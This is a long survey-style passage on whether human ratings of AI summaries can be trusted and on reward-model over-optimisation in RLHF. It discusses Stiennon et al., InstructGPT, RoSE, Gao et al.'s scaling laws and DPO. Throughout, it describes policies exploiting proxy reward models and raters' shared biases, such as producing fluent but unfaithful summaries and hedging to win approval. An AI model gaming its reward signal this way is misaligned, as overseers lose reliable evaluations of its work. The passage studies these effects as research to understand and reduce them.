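The phrase "evaluating on training data" overstates the problem in one respect, because the posts in the final test were new and the policy couldn't succeed by memorising which summaries the raters had liked. Training on people's choices also doesn't guarantee their approval, as the gymnastics summary shows. The high win rates are evidence that the reward model predicted the raters well on summaries similar to the starting model's, and that the policy learned from it, but they are much weaker evidence that the raters were right.

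Two things could inflate such a result. The policy might have learned the quirks of these particular people, in which case a new group of raters from the same background would rate its summaries lower. It might also have learned biases that most raters share, and then a new group would overrate the summaries just as much.

The comparison with supervised models is also hard to interpret, because those models had learned from the posters' summaries and had never seen the raters' choices. As nostalgebraist suggested, it would help to know how well supervised training would do if it also had access to the raters' judgement. Stiennon and colleagues agreed that a fair comparison would require using a similar amount of rater time to write good summaries for the model to imitate, and said they couldn't afford it. Without that comparison, we can't tell how much of the improvement came from reinforcement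 learning and how much came from training on what the judges like.

### Agreement with the researchers

Stiennon and colleagues defend their raters mainly on the grounds that the raters agreed with the researchers. On pairs of summaries from the 1.3B supervised model, raters made the same choice as researchers 77% (±2 points) of the time, while researchers agreed with one another 73% (±4 points) of the time. Given those margins of error, the two rates are hardly distinguishable.

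This is a clear improvement on 2019, when raters agreed with one another more than with the researchers. On pairs of summaries from the 1.3B model, raters matched researchers about 78% of the time but one another only 69%. The majority choice of three or more raters matched a researcher's 84% of the time. Raters would produce this pattern if they applied the researchers' standard with some random error, which a majority vote partly removes.

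The agreement was partly a result of the team training its raters towards the researchers' choices and dismissing people who differed too much. Agreement also depends heavily on which pairs people judge. In *The Impact of Preference Agreement in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Gooding and Mansoor (2023) found that raters split 11 to 11 on one pair in the same data and voted 22 to 0 on another. They argue that agreement largely reflects how far apart two summaries are in quality, so a dataset can have high agreement because its comparisons are easy.

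The most relevant figure is therefore the agreement rate in the final grading, where raters agreed with researchers 73% of the time and with one another equally often. Hired raters had made most of the training choices, so the researchers served as something like an outside panel. If the policy had mainly exploited the quirks of individual raters, the researchers would probably have agreed with the raters less often than the raters agreed with one another.

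But an agreement rate doesn't show which way the disagreements went. Suppose that raters choose the model's summary over the reference in 70 of 100 comparisons, and that a researcher agrees with them in 73. The researcher could have chosen the model's summary as few as 43 times, if the raters chose it in all 27 disagreements, or as many as 97 times, if the raters chose the reference in all 27. The researchers' own win rate for the model's summaries would show the direction much better.

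The researchers also wrote the instructions that ranked concision fifth, and they judged the same pairs of summaries with the same post in view, so they too could miss a smooth but false connection. Their agreement with the raters is moderate evidence that training didn't fit individual raters' quirks, but it doesn't rule out biases that both groups share or make them less likely.

### New texts and equal lengths

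Stiennon and colleagues also had their models summarise news articles without further training. Raters gave the 6.7B feedback model an average of 5.25 out of 7 for overall quality, compared with 4.41 for the supervised model trained on the same Reddit posts. The reference summaries for these articles scored 5.54, and T5, a Google model trained on the news references, scored 5.92. The feedback model's summaries averaged 175 characters, compared with 316 for T5's, and OpenAI reported that the feedback model would outscore the references if lengths were equal.

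This result makes it unlikely that the policy had learned only tricks specific to Reddit, such as ending with a request for advice. It doesn't answer nostalgebraist's objection, because the test used new texts but the same raters. As the comment on LessWrong had anticipated, the models that lost on news had not been trained on these raters' choices either. A rater who likes a certain kind of summary on Reddit may well like it in the news. The transfer test therefore doesn't rule out individual quirks or shared biases, though T5's higher score shows that a model could do well with these raters without being trained on their choices.

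Gooding and Mansoor provide a better check because they bring in other judges. They trained reward models on samples of 2,000 comparisons from the 2020 data, then compared the models' scores with experts' ratings of news summaries from a separate project. When the training comparisons were sampled at random, the rank correlation with the experts' ratings was 0.47 for coherence, 0.69 for factual consistency, 0.76 for fluency and 0.60 for relevance. The corresponding figures for ROUGE-1 were 0.25, 0.53, 0.52 and 0.41. The Reddit raters' preferences therefore overlapped considerably with those of experts who had different instructions, which is some evidence against explaining the raters' choices by individual quirks or shared biases. But the experts rated summaries from ordinary systems, and a reward model can rank those correctly while still misjudging summaries that a policy has optimised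 to score highly with it.

The length adjustment is the only reply that directly addresses a shared bias. If the fitted equation describes the effect of length correctly, most of the 6.7B model's advantage would remain if its summaries were no longer than the references. The figures on copying are a less formal check for the fault found in 2019. Both checks required someone to think of the bias and find a way to measure it. No similar adjustment exists for summaries that sound better informed than they are, so if the raters liked that quality, it still contributes to the 65%.

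### New raters for InstructGPT

Testing directly for individual raters' quirks requires new raters. OpenAI ran such a test two years later on InstructGPT, a version of its GPT-3 language model trained to follow instructions. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) used nearly the same method as in 2020, with about 40 raters. OpenAI then hired a separate group from the same two suppliers. These people had produced none of the training data and hadn't taken the screening test that the first group had to pass.

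The new raters preferred InstructGPT to GPT-3 at about the same rate as the original ones, who had chosen the largest version's outputs 85% of the time. Ouyang and colleagues concluded that their models weren't simply overfitting to the raters who had trained them.

A second experiment gives a rough measure of how much a reward model learns about particular people. The researchers divided their raters into five groups, trained reward models on four groups at a time, and tested them on the fifth. The reward models predicted the choices of people whose ratings they were trained on 72.4% of the time, and those of the left-out group 69.6% of the time. Guessing would give 50%, so the reward models kept about seven eighths of their advantage over guessing when tested on the left-out group. The small difference could still matter after heavy optimisation, so the new raters' verdict on the finished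 model is stronger evidence.

InstructGPT was a different system, and summaries made up only about 4% of its prompts, so these tests don't directly measure the 2020 summariser. But the method was almost identical and both teams hired through Upwork and Scale AI, so new raters would probably have confirmed most of the 2020 result too. *The N+ Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO* (2024) gives a further hint. It repeated the Reddit training with other language models, used GPT-3.5 instead of the original raters to grade the summaries, and still found gains that grew with model size, though GPT-3.5 had itself learned from human preferences.

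None of this addresses shared biases. The new raters agreed with one another 77.3% of the time, compared with 72.6% for the original raters, which suggests that they had a lot in common. A second group can reveal less about the first group's mistakes when people's tastes are similar.

InstructGPT's tendency to hedge illustrates the problem. When asked what happens if you fire a cannonball directly at a pumpkin at high speed, it answered that there was no way to predict this accurately, and listed factors such as the size of the ball and the material of the pumpkin. Ouyang and colleagues thought the pumpkin would probably explode completely. They suspected that the model hedged partly because they had told raters to reward "epistemic humility", or openness about the limits of one's knowledge, and the reward model had learned to favour hedged answers. A new rater who followed the same instruction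 would also favour these answers, and so would confirm the model's high score.

Ouyang and colleagues varied what they asked raters as well as which raters they used. They told raters to put helpfulness first during training, and truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final evaluation. They also asked about specific defects. On tasks where an answer should use only the text supplied, such as summarising, raters found invented information in 21% of InstructGPT's outputs and 41% of GPT-3's. Raters can miss an invention, especially if checking takes time, but length and tone are less likely to sway their answers about invented facts than their answers about which output is better.

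## News summaries rated with and without the article

Recruiting new raters can't reveal a preference that nearly all raters share, but changing what raters see might. If people give a summary much the same rating whether or not they have read the original text, the rating may depend little on how well the summary represents that text. In 2022, Liu and colleagues compared ratings of news summaries made with and without the article, using articles from CNN and the Daily Mail. The comparison was part of RoSE (Robust Summarization Evaluation), a collection of about 22,000 human annotations of summaries.

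### Four ways to rate a summary

Twelve automatic systems summarised 100 of the articles. Workers from Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks, then judged the summaries in four ways:

| Method | What the rater sees | What the rater decides | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Article-free rating | The summary alone | How good it seems as a summary of some longer news article, from 1 to 5 | 0.35 |
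| Article-based rating | The summary and the article | How well it captures the key points, from 1 to 5 | 0.22 |
| Reference-based rating | The summary and a human-written reference | How similar their information is, from 1 to 5 | 0.27 |
| Fact check | The summary, the reference and a list of facts | Whether each fact appears in the summary | 0.76 |

The last column gives Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance.

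The fact check takes the most preparation. The researchers spent about 150 hours splitting every reference in the collection into "atomic content units", each stating one fact with just enough context to make sense. Workers then marked which of these facts a summary contained, and its score was the fraction they found.

One reference describes a football match in which Arsenal's goalkeeper, David Ospina, collided with Chelsea's Oscar. The researchers drew nine facts from it, including that Chelsea weren't awarded a penalty, that the clash happened inside the box, and that Didier Drogba replaced Oscar. A summary by BRIO, a model trained on this dataset's references, contained seven of the nine facts, and GPT-3's contained three. GPT-3's summary mentioned a collision with "the opposing goalkeeper" but never named Ospina, so it got no credit for the fact that Ospina is a goalkeeper. It also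 included a sentence about television pundits who thought the referee should have penalised the collision, which counted for nothing because the reference doesn't mention them.

A summary could score well just by being long, so Liu and colleagues also calculated an adjusted score. They multiply the score of any summary longer than the reference by e^((1 − L)/2), where L is the summary's length divided by the reference's. A summary 1.5 times as long as the reference keeps 78% of its score, and one twice as long keeps 61%. They chose the divisor 2 to remove the relationship between score and length on this dataset.

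The agreement of 0.76 measures only whether raters agreed that a given fact was in a summary. The person who wrote the reference had already decided which facts belong in a summary. Agreement was lowest for article-based rating, which is the usual way to evaluate a summary.

### How little the article changed

Averaging over the 100 articles gives each system one score per method. These are the correlations across the 12 systems, using the length-adjusted fact check:

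| | Article-free | Article-based | Reference-based | Fact check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Article-based rating | 0.926 | – | −0.247 | −0.093 |
| Reference-based rating | −0.061 | −0.247 | – | 0.762 |
| Summary length | 0.833 | 0.875 | −0.550 | −0.296 |

People who hadn't seen the article favored nearly the same systems as people who had, and both kinds of rating rose with summary length. Article-based and reference-based ratings should both measure whether a summary has the important information, but they were not positively correlated.

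Length doesn't fully explain the correlation between ratings made with and without the article. When we control for length using the figures above, the correlation is still about 0.74, though this estimate is rough because it comes from only 12 systems.

Careful raters could also produce a high correlation. A garbled summary is bad whether or not raters have read the article, and a longer summary usually covers more. All 12 systems had learned from the same dataset, so they may have differed mainly in ways visible from the summary alone. Reading the article would then confirm most first impressions. It may also have changed raters' minds about particular summaries without favouring any one system. Among summaries of the same article, the correlation between the two kinds of rating was only 0.526.

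Liu and colleagues therefore looked at four people who had each rated about 20 examples. Each person's article-based scores had an average correlation of 0.404 with their own article-free scores and 0.188 with other people's article-based scores for the same summaries. If the article's content had largely determined the ratings, people who read the same article should have agreed with one another more than this.

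This is suggestive, but there were only four raters. Each summary had only a few ratings, so the average of the other raters' scores was noisy, which lowers the 0.188. Raters may also have remembered their earlier scores. Individual tastes tend to cancel out over a large group, so a model can gain mainly from tastes that most raters share. The averages for the 12 systems are better evidence of those shared tastes.

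Raters may also read only part of the article. In *Is human scoring the best criteria for summary evaluation?*, Vasilyev and Bohannon (2020) looked for signs of this using an automatic measure that hides words in a text and tests how much a summary helps a language model guess them. On 1,600 expert-rated summaries, the measure matched the experts' scores better when it used only the neighbouring sentences that the summary helped with most. The experts may likewise have checked each summary against one promising passage, though this is inferred from correlations.

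A result can be statistically clear even if raters judged the wrong thing. On these 100 articles, article-free and article-based ratings separated the systems more reliably than reference-based ratings did, even though individual raters often disagreed. A preference unrelated to the article favors the same systems on every article, so a larger sample makes its effect clearer.

### GPT-3 and the risk of overfitting

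Liu and colleagues also collected ratings for GPT-3, for T0 (a model trained on many tasks, including summarisation), for BRIO and BART, which had both learned from this dataset's references, and for the references themselves:

| Summaries from | Article-free | Article-based | Reference-based | Facts covered | Average length |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 3.72 | 3.76 | 2.74 | 26.8% | 69.5 words |
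| BART | 3.58 | 3.52 | 2.93 | 36.7% | 69.5 words |
| BRIO | 3.51 | 3.49 | 3.07 | 42.9% | 66.4 words |
| T0 | 3.33 | 3.24 | 2.84 | 29.5% | 61.6 words |
| Human references | 2.85 | 2.94 | – | – | 54.9 words |

Raters ranked the five sets of summaries in the same order with and without the article, and put GPT-3's first. GPT-3 came last of the four systems on coverage of facts, and its summaries were as long as BART's on average, so raters must have preferred them for some other reason.

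Based on these results, Liu and colleagues warn that models tuned on human feedback may overfit raters' general preferences. If raters like a certain tone regardless of the article, a reward model will probably learn that preference easily, because it applies to every example. The policy can then raise its score by adopting the tone, without getting better at finding the main points.

GPT-3's scores fit this account but don't prove it. The version tested, text-davinci-002, hadn't been trained by reinforcement learning against a reward model. According to OpenAI's description, relayed in the LessWrong discussion *Update to mysteries of mode collapse*, it had learned by imitating human-written examples and model outputs that labelers had rated 7 out of 7. According to Scale's *How Much Better is OpenAI's Newest GPT-3 Model?*, its successor, davinci-003, was trained against a reward model. Imitating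 top-rated outputs also passes on raters' tastes, but probably less strongly than reinforcement learning does.

The comparison also lacks the same model without human feedback. Zhang and colleagues included one in their ratings of news summaries. With no examples, the original GPT-3 scored only 2.65 out of 5 for coherence and 3.50 for relevance, against 4.15 and 4.60 for the version trained on feedback. But the original model often ignored the instruction to summarise. When both models saw five example summaries first, the original scored 3.95 and 4.34, and the feedback-trained version 4.13 and 4.49. So most of the benefit of feedback came from getting the model to attempt the task. The remaining gaps of 0.18 and 0.15 limit how much overfitting could have raised the scores, although GPT-3's lead over BART in RoSE was also only 0.24.

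A direct test would have people rate a model's summaries from before and after training on human feedback, with and without reading the article, and would also check the summaries' facts. If training raised both kinds of rating but the summaries covered no more of the important facts, overfitting would be the likely explanation.

### How far to trust the references

GPT-3's last place means only that its summaries shared few facts with the references. Those references are weak, as earlier sections described, and a good summary may include different facts. A reader of the football report might well care more about the pundits' verdict on the collision than about who replaced Oscar.

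Zhang and colleagues' freelance writers did much better than the references. On articles from this dataset and from XSum, a set of BBC articles, raters gave the writers' summaries 4.26 for relevance, GPT-3's 4.40 and the original references 3.45. The writers and GPT-3 tied in a direct comparison of summaries of nearly equal length, about 53 and 52 words. GPT-3's large lead over the references in RoSE is therefore probably due in large part to the weakness of the references. Although the direct comparison was a tie overall, raters' tastes differed, as described earlier. Their agreement on which summary was better had an alpha of just 0.07, compared with 0.32 on which contained more facts.

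Better references can also make automatic scores more reliable. On XSum, summaries that overlapped more with the original references tended to be rated less faithful to the article. When Zhang and colleagues measured overlap with the freelance writers' summaries instead, summaries with more overlap tended to be rated more faithful.

Later work by several of the RoSE researchers is consistent with this. In *On Learning to Summarize with Large Language Models as References*, Liu, Shi and colleagues (2023) trained BART again using summaries and rankings from language models. Human experts judged the best version equal to or better than GPT-3.5 in 50% of cases, compared with 4% for the BART trained on the original references.

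Scoring models by overlap with references is also partly circular. BART and BRIO had learned from this dataset what its references usually include, while GPT-3 had only a prompt. The fact check therefore favored models trained on references, and the Reddit raters of 2020 may likewise have favored models trained on their own choices, so neither ranking is neutral between the two kinds of training.

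Weak references can explain why GPT-3 covered few of the facts in them, and why article-based ratings didn't rise with reference-based ones. They can't explain the correlation of 0.926, because it is between two sets of ratings that raters gave without seeing any references.

That correlation is also the least affected by the small number of systems. With 12 systems, a standard approximation gives it a 95% range of about 0.75 to 0.98. The range for the −0.247 correlation between article-based and reference-based ratings is about −0.72 to 0.38, which includes a moderate positive relationship. One hundred articles is also a small sample for comparing similar systems. Liu and colleagues estimate that a fact check on 100 articles has about a 20% chance of detecting a difference between systems whose ROUGE-1 recall differs by one or two points, and that the chance is about 50% with 500 articles.

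### Five models from 2026

*Summarization is Not Dead Yet*, from June 2026, follows one of RoSE's recommendations, to ask raters about specific qualities. Besides the AI judges described earlier, it had human raters compare references with summaries by GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, Qwen3.5 and Kimi K2.5. The sources were Chinese web novels, scientific papers to be explained to the public, groups of news articles about the same event, recorded conference talks, and European Union laws in 24 languages.

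Three raters judged the summaries of each of 1,820 sources. They saw the source and all six summaries in random order, and didn't know that a person had written one of them. They scored each summary from 1 to 5 for informativeness, faithfulness, coherence and conciseness, and then ranked all six. Of 787 candidate raters, only 167 passed a test that required their scores to correlate with an expert's by at least 0.65 on every quality. Agreement between raters (alpha) was at least 0.70 for every quality on every dataset, compared with 0.22 for article-based ratings in RoSE.

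The human references ranked above each model 66% to 90% of the time. They scored 0.17 to 0.51 points higher on informativeness and faithfulness, depending on the model. GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0.13 to 0.25 points higher than the references on coherence. Conciseness scores differed clearly between the references and only one of the five models.

To check whether the models had already seen the references in training, the researchers had 81 people write 120 new summaries. The writers followed the models' instructions, could consult books and websites but not AI tools, and had up to two hours for each source. This table gives the average score of the new human summaries minus the average for the five models:

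| Source | Informativeness | Faithfulness | Coherence | Conciseness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese novels | +0.45 | +0.38 | −0.08 | −0.03 |
| Scientific papers | +0.43 | +0.45 | −0.08 | −0.05 |
| News | +0.44 | +0.38 | −0.08 | +0.08 |
| Conference talks | +0.39 | +0.32 | −0.09 | −0.03 |
| EU laws | +0.51 | +0.44 | −0.05 | −0.07 |

On every dataset, the new summaries led by more in informativeness and faithfulness than the original references did on the same sources. The result therefore doesn't depend on unusually good references. Two hours is generous, though. Zhang and colleagues' freelance writers needed about 12 to 15 minutes per article, but those articles were much shorter.

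Different prompts reduced the human advantage only slightly. On a separate set of 120 sources, human summaries won 71% of comparisons on informativeness and 68% on faithfulness. These figures fell to 66% and 65% when the models first listed the source's main claims, and to 69% and 64% when the models checked and revised their own drafts.

Faithfulness is hard to judge without the source. In a small demonstration, the researchers gave the five models the text of their own paper and asked for an abstract. All five made at least one mistake. Claude's abstract named the wrong measure of agreement, Cohen's kappa instead of Krippendorff's alpha, and counted eight linguistic measures instead of seven. The sentences read well, so a rater who hadn't seen the paper would have no reason to mark them down.

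The summaries were coherent but weaker in content, as one would expect if the models had overfitted to raters' general preferences. This could also happen because fluent writing is easier to learn than deciding what matters in a long text. The experiment didn't compare models trained with and without human feedback, so its results don't show which explanation is right.

It is also unclear why humans did so much better here than in earlier work. The raters scored each quality separately, but that can't be the whole reason, because their overall rankings also favoured the human summaries. Scoring each quality first may still have made them more attentive to content. Source length also seems to matter, and many of the sources were much longer than a single news story. When AI judges scored the summaries of scientific papers, the human lead in informativeness was 0.18 points for the shortest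 third of papers and 0.54 for the longest third.

Human writers don't always come out ahead when raters score separate qualities. In *References Matter* (2025), three master's students rated summaries of 48 documents for coherence, consistency, fluency and relevance, and usually scored language models above human writers. That test was much smaller and used older models. *Ten Headache Specialists versus Artificial Intelligence for Clinical Literature Summarization* (2026), a small medical comparison, slightly favoured people, with 52% of the specialists' responses ranking the human-written summary first.

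The specialists also identified the human summary correctly in 64% of responses. Raters who can recognise human writing may favour it for reasons unrelated to the article, just as RoSE's raters may have favoured GPT-3's style. The raters in *Summarization is Not Dead Yet* weren't told that any summary was human, but they could have noticed the human summaries' more varied vocabulary and more complex sentences. Having raters score the same summaries without the article would show how much of the human summaries' lead remains.

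## Over-optimisation measured with a simulated rater

Human ratings are too expensive to use for tracing in detail how a policy goes wrong as optimisation increases. Each point on the curve needs enough judgements to measure a small change in preference, and fitting a formula takes many points. In 2020, Stiennon and colleagues found that human raters liked summaries less once they were over-optimised, but could say only roughly where the decline began. In 2022, Gao and colleagues avoided the cost by using a model in place of human raters.

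### A model in the raters' place

The researchers used the 6-billion-parameter reward model from the InstructGPT project as their "gold" reward model, treating its scores as the truth. A policy wrote pairs of answers to InstructGPT prompts, and the gold model marked the answer it scored higher in each pair as preferred. The researchers then trained smaller reward models, called proxies, on up to 90,000 of these comparisons. The proxies had between 3 million and 3 billion parameters.

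They then optimised a policy with 1.2 billion parameters against one proxy at a time, by best-of-n sampling or by reinforcement learning. They recorded the gold score but never optimised the policy against it. If a proxy had copied the gold model perfectly, the two scores would have risen together. The researchers shifted the scores so that the starting policy averaged zero, and scaled the gold scores to have a variance of 1.

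One of the prompts was a riddle: "What is full of holes but still holds water?" These are some of the answers that a proxy with 12 million parameters picked as n grew:

| n | Answer picked | Proxy score | Gold score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A ramble about mussels and clams | −0.19 | −0.52 |
| 10 | A sponge | 0.23 | 0.48 |
| 100 | A tornado, with "winds full of sharp debris" | 0.90 | −0.34 |
| 3,000 | A bore hole drilled into rock | 0.90 | 0.27 |
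| 30,000 | A pothole that lets water in | 0.95 | 0.55 |

The proxy score never falls as the sample grows, because a larger sample always contains the earlier candidates. The gold score for a single prompt moves up and down, but its average over many prompts follows a smooth curve that rises, flattens and then falls.

### Two fitted formulas

Gao and colleagues plotted the average gold score against d, the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy. They chose the square root because KL divergence behaves like a squared distance. For best-of-n, the gold score R follows

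R(d) = d(α − βd),

and for reinforcement learning it follows

R(d) = d(α − β log d).

The constants α and β come from fitting the curve, and they differ between the two methods and between proxies. This β is unrelated to the KL penalty weight, also written as β in earlier sections.

The formulas came from trial and error, not from a theory, so how well they predict new data matters more than how well they fit the old data. The researchers settled on the best-of-n formula when they had data only up to n = 1,000, a KL divergence of about 5.9 nats (the unit used with natural logarithms). They then ran the experiment up to n = 60,000, about 10 nats, and the formula predicted the new scores well. The reinforcement learning formula has an infinite slope at d = 0, so it can't be right for very small amounts of training, but the alternatives the researchers tried extrapolated worse or needed another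 constant.

The distances for best-of-n are slightly uncertain. Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, proved that the usual expression for the KL divergence, log n − (n − 1)/n, is only an upper bound. If a model has just two equally likely outputs, the true divergence never exceeds log 2, or 0.69, while the expression grows without limit as n increases. The expression is accurate when the same output is unlikely to appear twice among the n samples. For n = 1,000, that requires every output to have a probability far below one in a million. Paragraph-long answers usually meet this condition, but short answers like "A sponge" may not.

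### Where the curves peak

The best-of-n formula describes a parabola. Its slope, α − 2βd, is zero at d = α/(2β), where the score peaks at α²/(4β). (A caption in the paper mistakenly gives α/(2β), the distance at the peak, as the maximum score.) The score returns to zero at d = α/β.

For reinforcement learning, the slope is α − β log d − β. It is zero when log d = α/β − 1, so the score peaks at d = e^(α/β − 1). The score at that point is β × d. It returns to zero at d = e^(α/β), which is e (about 2.7) times the distance of the peak.

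Suppose that a best-of-n curve has α = 1 and β = 0.25, values invented for easy arithmetic. The peak is at d = 2, a KL divergence of 4 nats, and its height is 1:

| n | KL divergence (nats) | d | Gold score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 1.8 | 1.35 | 0.90 |
| 147 | 4.0 | 2.00 | 1.00 |
| 1,000 | 5.9 | 2.43 | 0.95 |
| 60,000 | 10.0 | 3.16 | 0.66 |
| 24 million | 16.0 | 4.00 | 0 |

Nearly all the benefit arrives with the first few samples, and this doesn't depend on the invented values. A policy that stops at a quarter of the peak's KL divergence always gets three quarters of the peak score under the best-of-n formula, and about 85% under the reinforcement learning formula. Overshooting the peak by the same factor loses more of the score. At four times the peak's KL divergence, the best-of-n formula predicts that the policy loses the whole gain, and the reinforcement learning formula predicts that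 it loses 39%.

A reinforcement learning curve with α = 0.6 and β = 0.2 peaks at d = e², or 7.4, a KL divergence of 55 nats, with a gold score of 1.48. If β is 0.15 instead, the peak moves to 403 nats and the gold score there roughly doubles to 3.0. The distance to the peak depends exponentially on α/β, so a modest error in estimating β makes the forecast of when to stop badly wrong.

### Size, data and the KL penalty

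Larger proxies gave better gold scores. In both formulas, β fell by roughly the same amount each time the proxy doubled in size. For reinforcement learning, the same α worked for every proxy size, so β alone accounted for the differences between proxies. The researchers could use these patterns to predict the peak gold score for a proxy of a given size.

More data also helped, though less consistently. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, proxies of every size predicted the gold model's choices barely better than chance. Repeating the same data made little difference. On the loss described in the first section, where guessing scores log 2, or about 0.693, proxies scored 0.686 after one pass over 2,000 comparisons and 0.684 after four passes, but 0.655 after one pass over 8,000. Larger proxies needed about as many comparisons as smaller ones to do noticeably better than chance, but that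 result contradicted other findings inside OpenAI and may be peculiar to this experiment.

Gao and colleagues compared policies with 1.2 and 6 billion parameters and found that the larger one didn't exploit the proxy's mistakes sooner. Its gold score started higher and improved less, but it peaked at almost the same KL divergence, and the gap between proxy and gold scores was nearly the same. Two sizes are too few to establish a trend.

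Reinforcement learning needed far more KL divergence than best-of-n for the same improvement. Best-of-n searches close to the starting policy, and its divergence grows roughly with log n. Reinforcement learning builds each step on the last, and its divergence grew roughly with the square of the number of steps. A KL divergence of 10 nats therefore reflects much more optimisation in best-of-n than in reinforcement learning. The two methods looked more alike when the researchers plotted gold score against proxy score, although reinforcement learning eventually reached a higher peak gold score.

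The researchers set the KL penalty to zero for most of the reinforcement learning runs. When they varied it, the gold score at any given KL divergence stayed the same. The penalty made training settle at a lower KL divergence, much as stopping early would have done. It also raised the proxy score at a given KL divergence, which widened the gap between the two scores. The researchers warned that this result might be sensitive to their training settings.

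### Reading the formulas through Goodhart's law

The two constants can be compared with the variants of Goodhart's law. In these experiments the proxy score rose roughly in proportion to d. If regressional error were the only error, the gold score would also rise in proportion to d, but less steeply. Gao and colleagues therefore interpret the difference between the proxy's slope and α as the regressional part of the error.

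"Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization" attributes the β term, which turns the curve downwards, mainly to the extremal variant. If that is right, β would fall as the proxy reward model grows because larger models remain more accurate on unfamiliar outputs. Causal errors would look much like regressional ones on these curves, and an adversarial policy could depart from the curves altogether.

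This is an interpretation of two fitted constants, and no experiment in the paper separates the causes. Later work supports the part about unfamiliar outputs. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) attributes over-optimisation to training the reward model on the starting policy's outputs and then using it to score a different policy's. According to its analysis, standard training may not reach the best policy even with unlimited data from the starting policy.

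The formula can also be used to predict the effect of collecting fresh comparisons during training. Suppose training covers the distance d in k equal rounds with a new proxy for each, α and β stay the same, and distances add up. Each round then contributes (d/k)(α − β log(d/k)), and the total is d(α − β log d + β log k). The extra βd log k comes entirely from the term linked to unfamiliar outputs, and the regressional loss remains. Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, ran four such rounds with a different gold model and found that the gains flattened after the third and some over-optimisation remained.

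### The same curve without a reward model

Direct Preference Optimization (DPO) and similar methods train the policy directly on the recorded choices, without a reward model. One might hope this would prevent over-optimisation, since there is no separate score to exploit.

The method rests on a piece of algebra. If training maximises a reward r minus a KL penalty of weight β, the best possible policy π gives each output a probability proportional to π₀(y|x) × e^(r(x,y)/β), where π₀ is the starting model. Turned round, this says that r equals β log(π(y|x) / π₀(y|x)) plus a term that depends only on the prompt. That term cancels when two outputs for the same prompt are compared, so the Bradley–Terry rule becomes

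P(A preferred to B) = σ(β log(π(A)/π₀(A)) − β log(π(B)/π₀(B))).

Developers can adjust the policy until this formula fits the raters' choices. The policy then serves as its own reward model, and an output's implied reward is high if training has made it much more likely.

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) tested DPO and two related methods, IPO and SLiC, which fit the same difference with other loss functions. They trained models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters on 92,000 comparisons of the 2020 Reddit summaries, using seven values of β for each. A lower β lets the policy move further. GPT-4 then compared the models' summaries of 256 held-out posts with the summaries in the dataset.

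The win rates again rose and then fell as the KL divergence increased. Policies with a loose KL limit often did best after seeing only a quarter of the data, and got worse as they trained on the rest. The 1-billion-parameter models moved furthest from their starting point and began to decline almost at once. The largest models were less prone to decline, and under IPO they showed little or none.

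Gao's formula for reinforcement learning fitted the win rates well, with half the error of a quadratic in the KL divergence. But a quadratic in d, which is the form of the best-of-n formula, fitted about equally well. The data therefore support a hump-shaped curve in d, but do not favour the logarithmic formula over the quadratic one.

Rafailov and colleagues attribute the over-optimisation to how little the recorded choices constrain the trained policy. The loss depends only on the outputs that raters compared, which are a minute fraction of all possible ones. Suppose a prompt has three possible answers, and one rater preferred the first to the second while another preferred the second to the first. If the starting model found those two equally likely, the loss is lowest whenever the trained policy also gives them equal probability. The policy could give each of them a probability of one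 half, or it could give both almost none and produce the third answer, which no rater has seen, almost every time. In a small artificial task with a single recorded preference, all three methods moved a substantial share of probability onto sequences absent from the data.

In Gao's experiment, the gold model both supplied the labels and did the final scoring, so any gap between proxy and gold scores came from the proxy. In the test of DPO, people supplied the labels and GPT-4 judged the results. A policy could score worse with GPT-4 because it had moved beyond what the raters' choices covered, or because it had learned something that those raters liked but GPT-4 scores lower. The curve's similar shape to Gao's suggests the first explanation but doesn't exclude the second.

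### How general the hump is

The rise and fall has turned up in many settings since 2022. In their survey, Wang and colleagues call it remarkably consistent across training methods and model sizes. But an imperfect proxy doesn't always produce it. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) gives a simple counterexample, a proxy that equals the true reward plus a constant. All its scores are wrong, but it ranks every output correctly, so best-of-n works as well with this proxy as with the true reward. The same paper cites a 2025 analysis that found four possible courses for the true reward: steady improvement, a rise followed by a fall, an immediate decline, and a decline followed by a recovery. The outcome depends on whether the proxy's errors favour the outputs that optimisation makes more common.

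A policy can also get worse in some respects while its gold score rises. *CriticHack* (2026) describes robot policies whose overall success rate went up during training while one kind of failure became more frequent. The researchers could see both trends because they took the results from the simulator's own record, independently of the reward, and the rising average alone would not have shown the failure.

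### What the number of comparisons buys

Gao and colleagues suspected that their formulas had a deeper theoretical basis, and they found no clean rule for the effect of data. *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, September 2026) proposed such a rule. If developers have M comparisons and let the policy move by at most K nats, the largest gain they can achieve in gold reward grows as √min(log M, K). The smaller of log M and K sets the limit, and increasing the other doesn't raise it.

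Their model strips the problem down to picking from a list. Every possible output has a gold reward drawn independently from the same normal distribution. A prompt makes a random fraction p of the outputs suitable as answers. The developer sees M comparisons, made without advance knowledge of the prompt or the rewards, and must then pick a suitable output. Measure the gain in standard deviations of the gold reward above the average. The theorem says that

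gain ≤ √(2 min(K, log(1 + 2pM))).

The proof consists of two separate bounds, one for each quantity in the minimum.

The first bound is that a policy K nats from the starting policy can raise the average reward by at most √(2K). The starting policy chooses outputs independently of their rewards, so its reward x, measured from the mean, is normally distributed with variance 1. By a standard inequality, for any positive number t, t × gain is at most K plus the logarithm of the average of e^(tx) under the starting policy. For a normal variable that logarithm is t²/2, so the gain is at most K/t + t/2. This bound is tightest at t = √(2K), where it equals √(2K). This accounts for the square root of KL divergence that Gao and colleagues had found by experiment.

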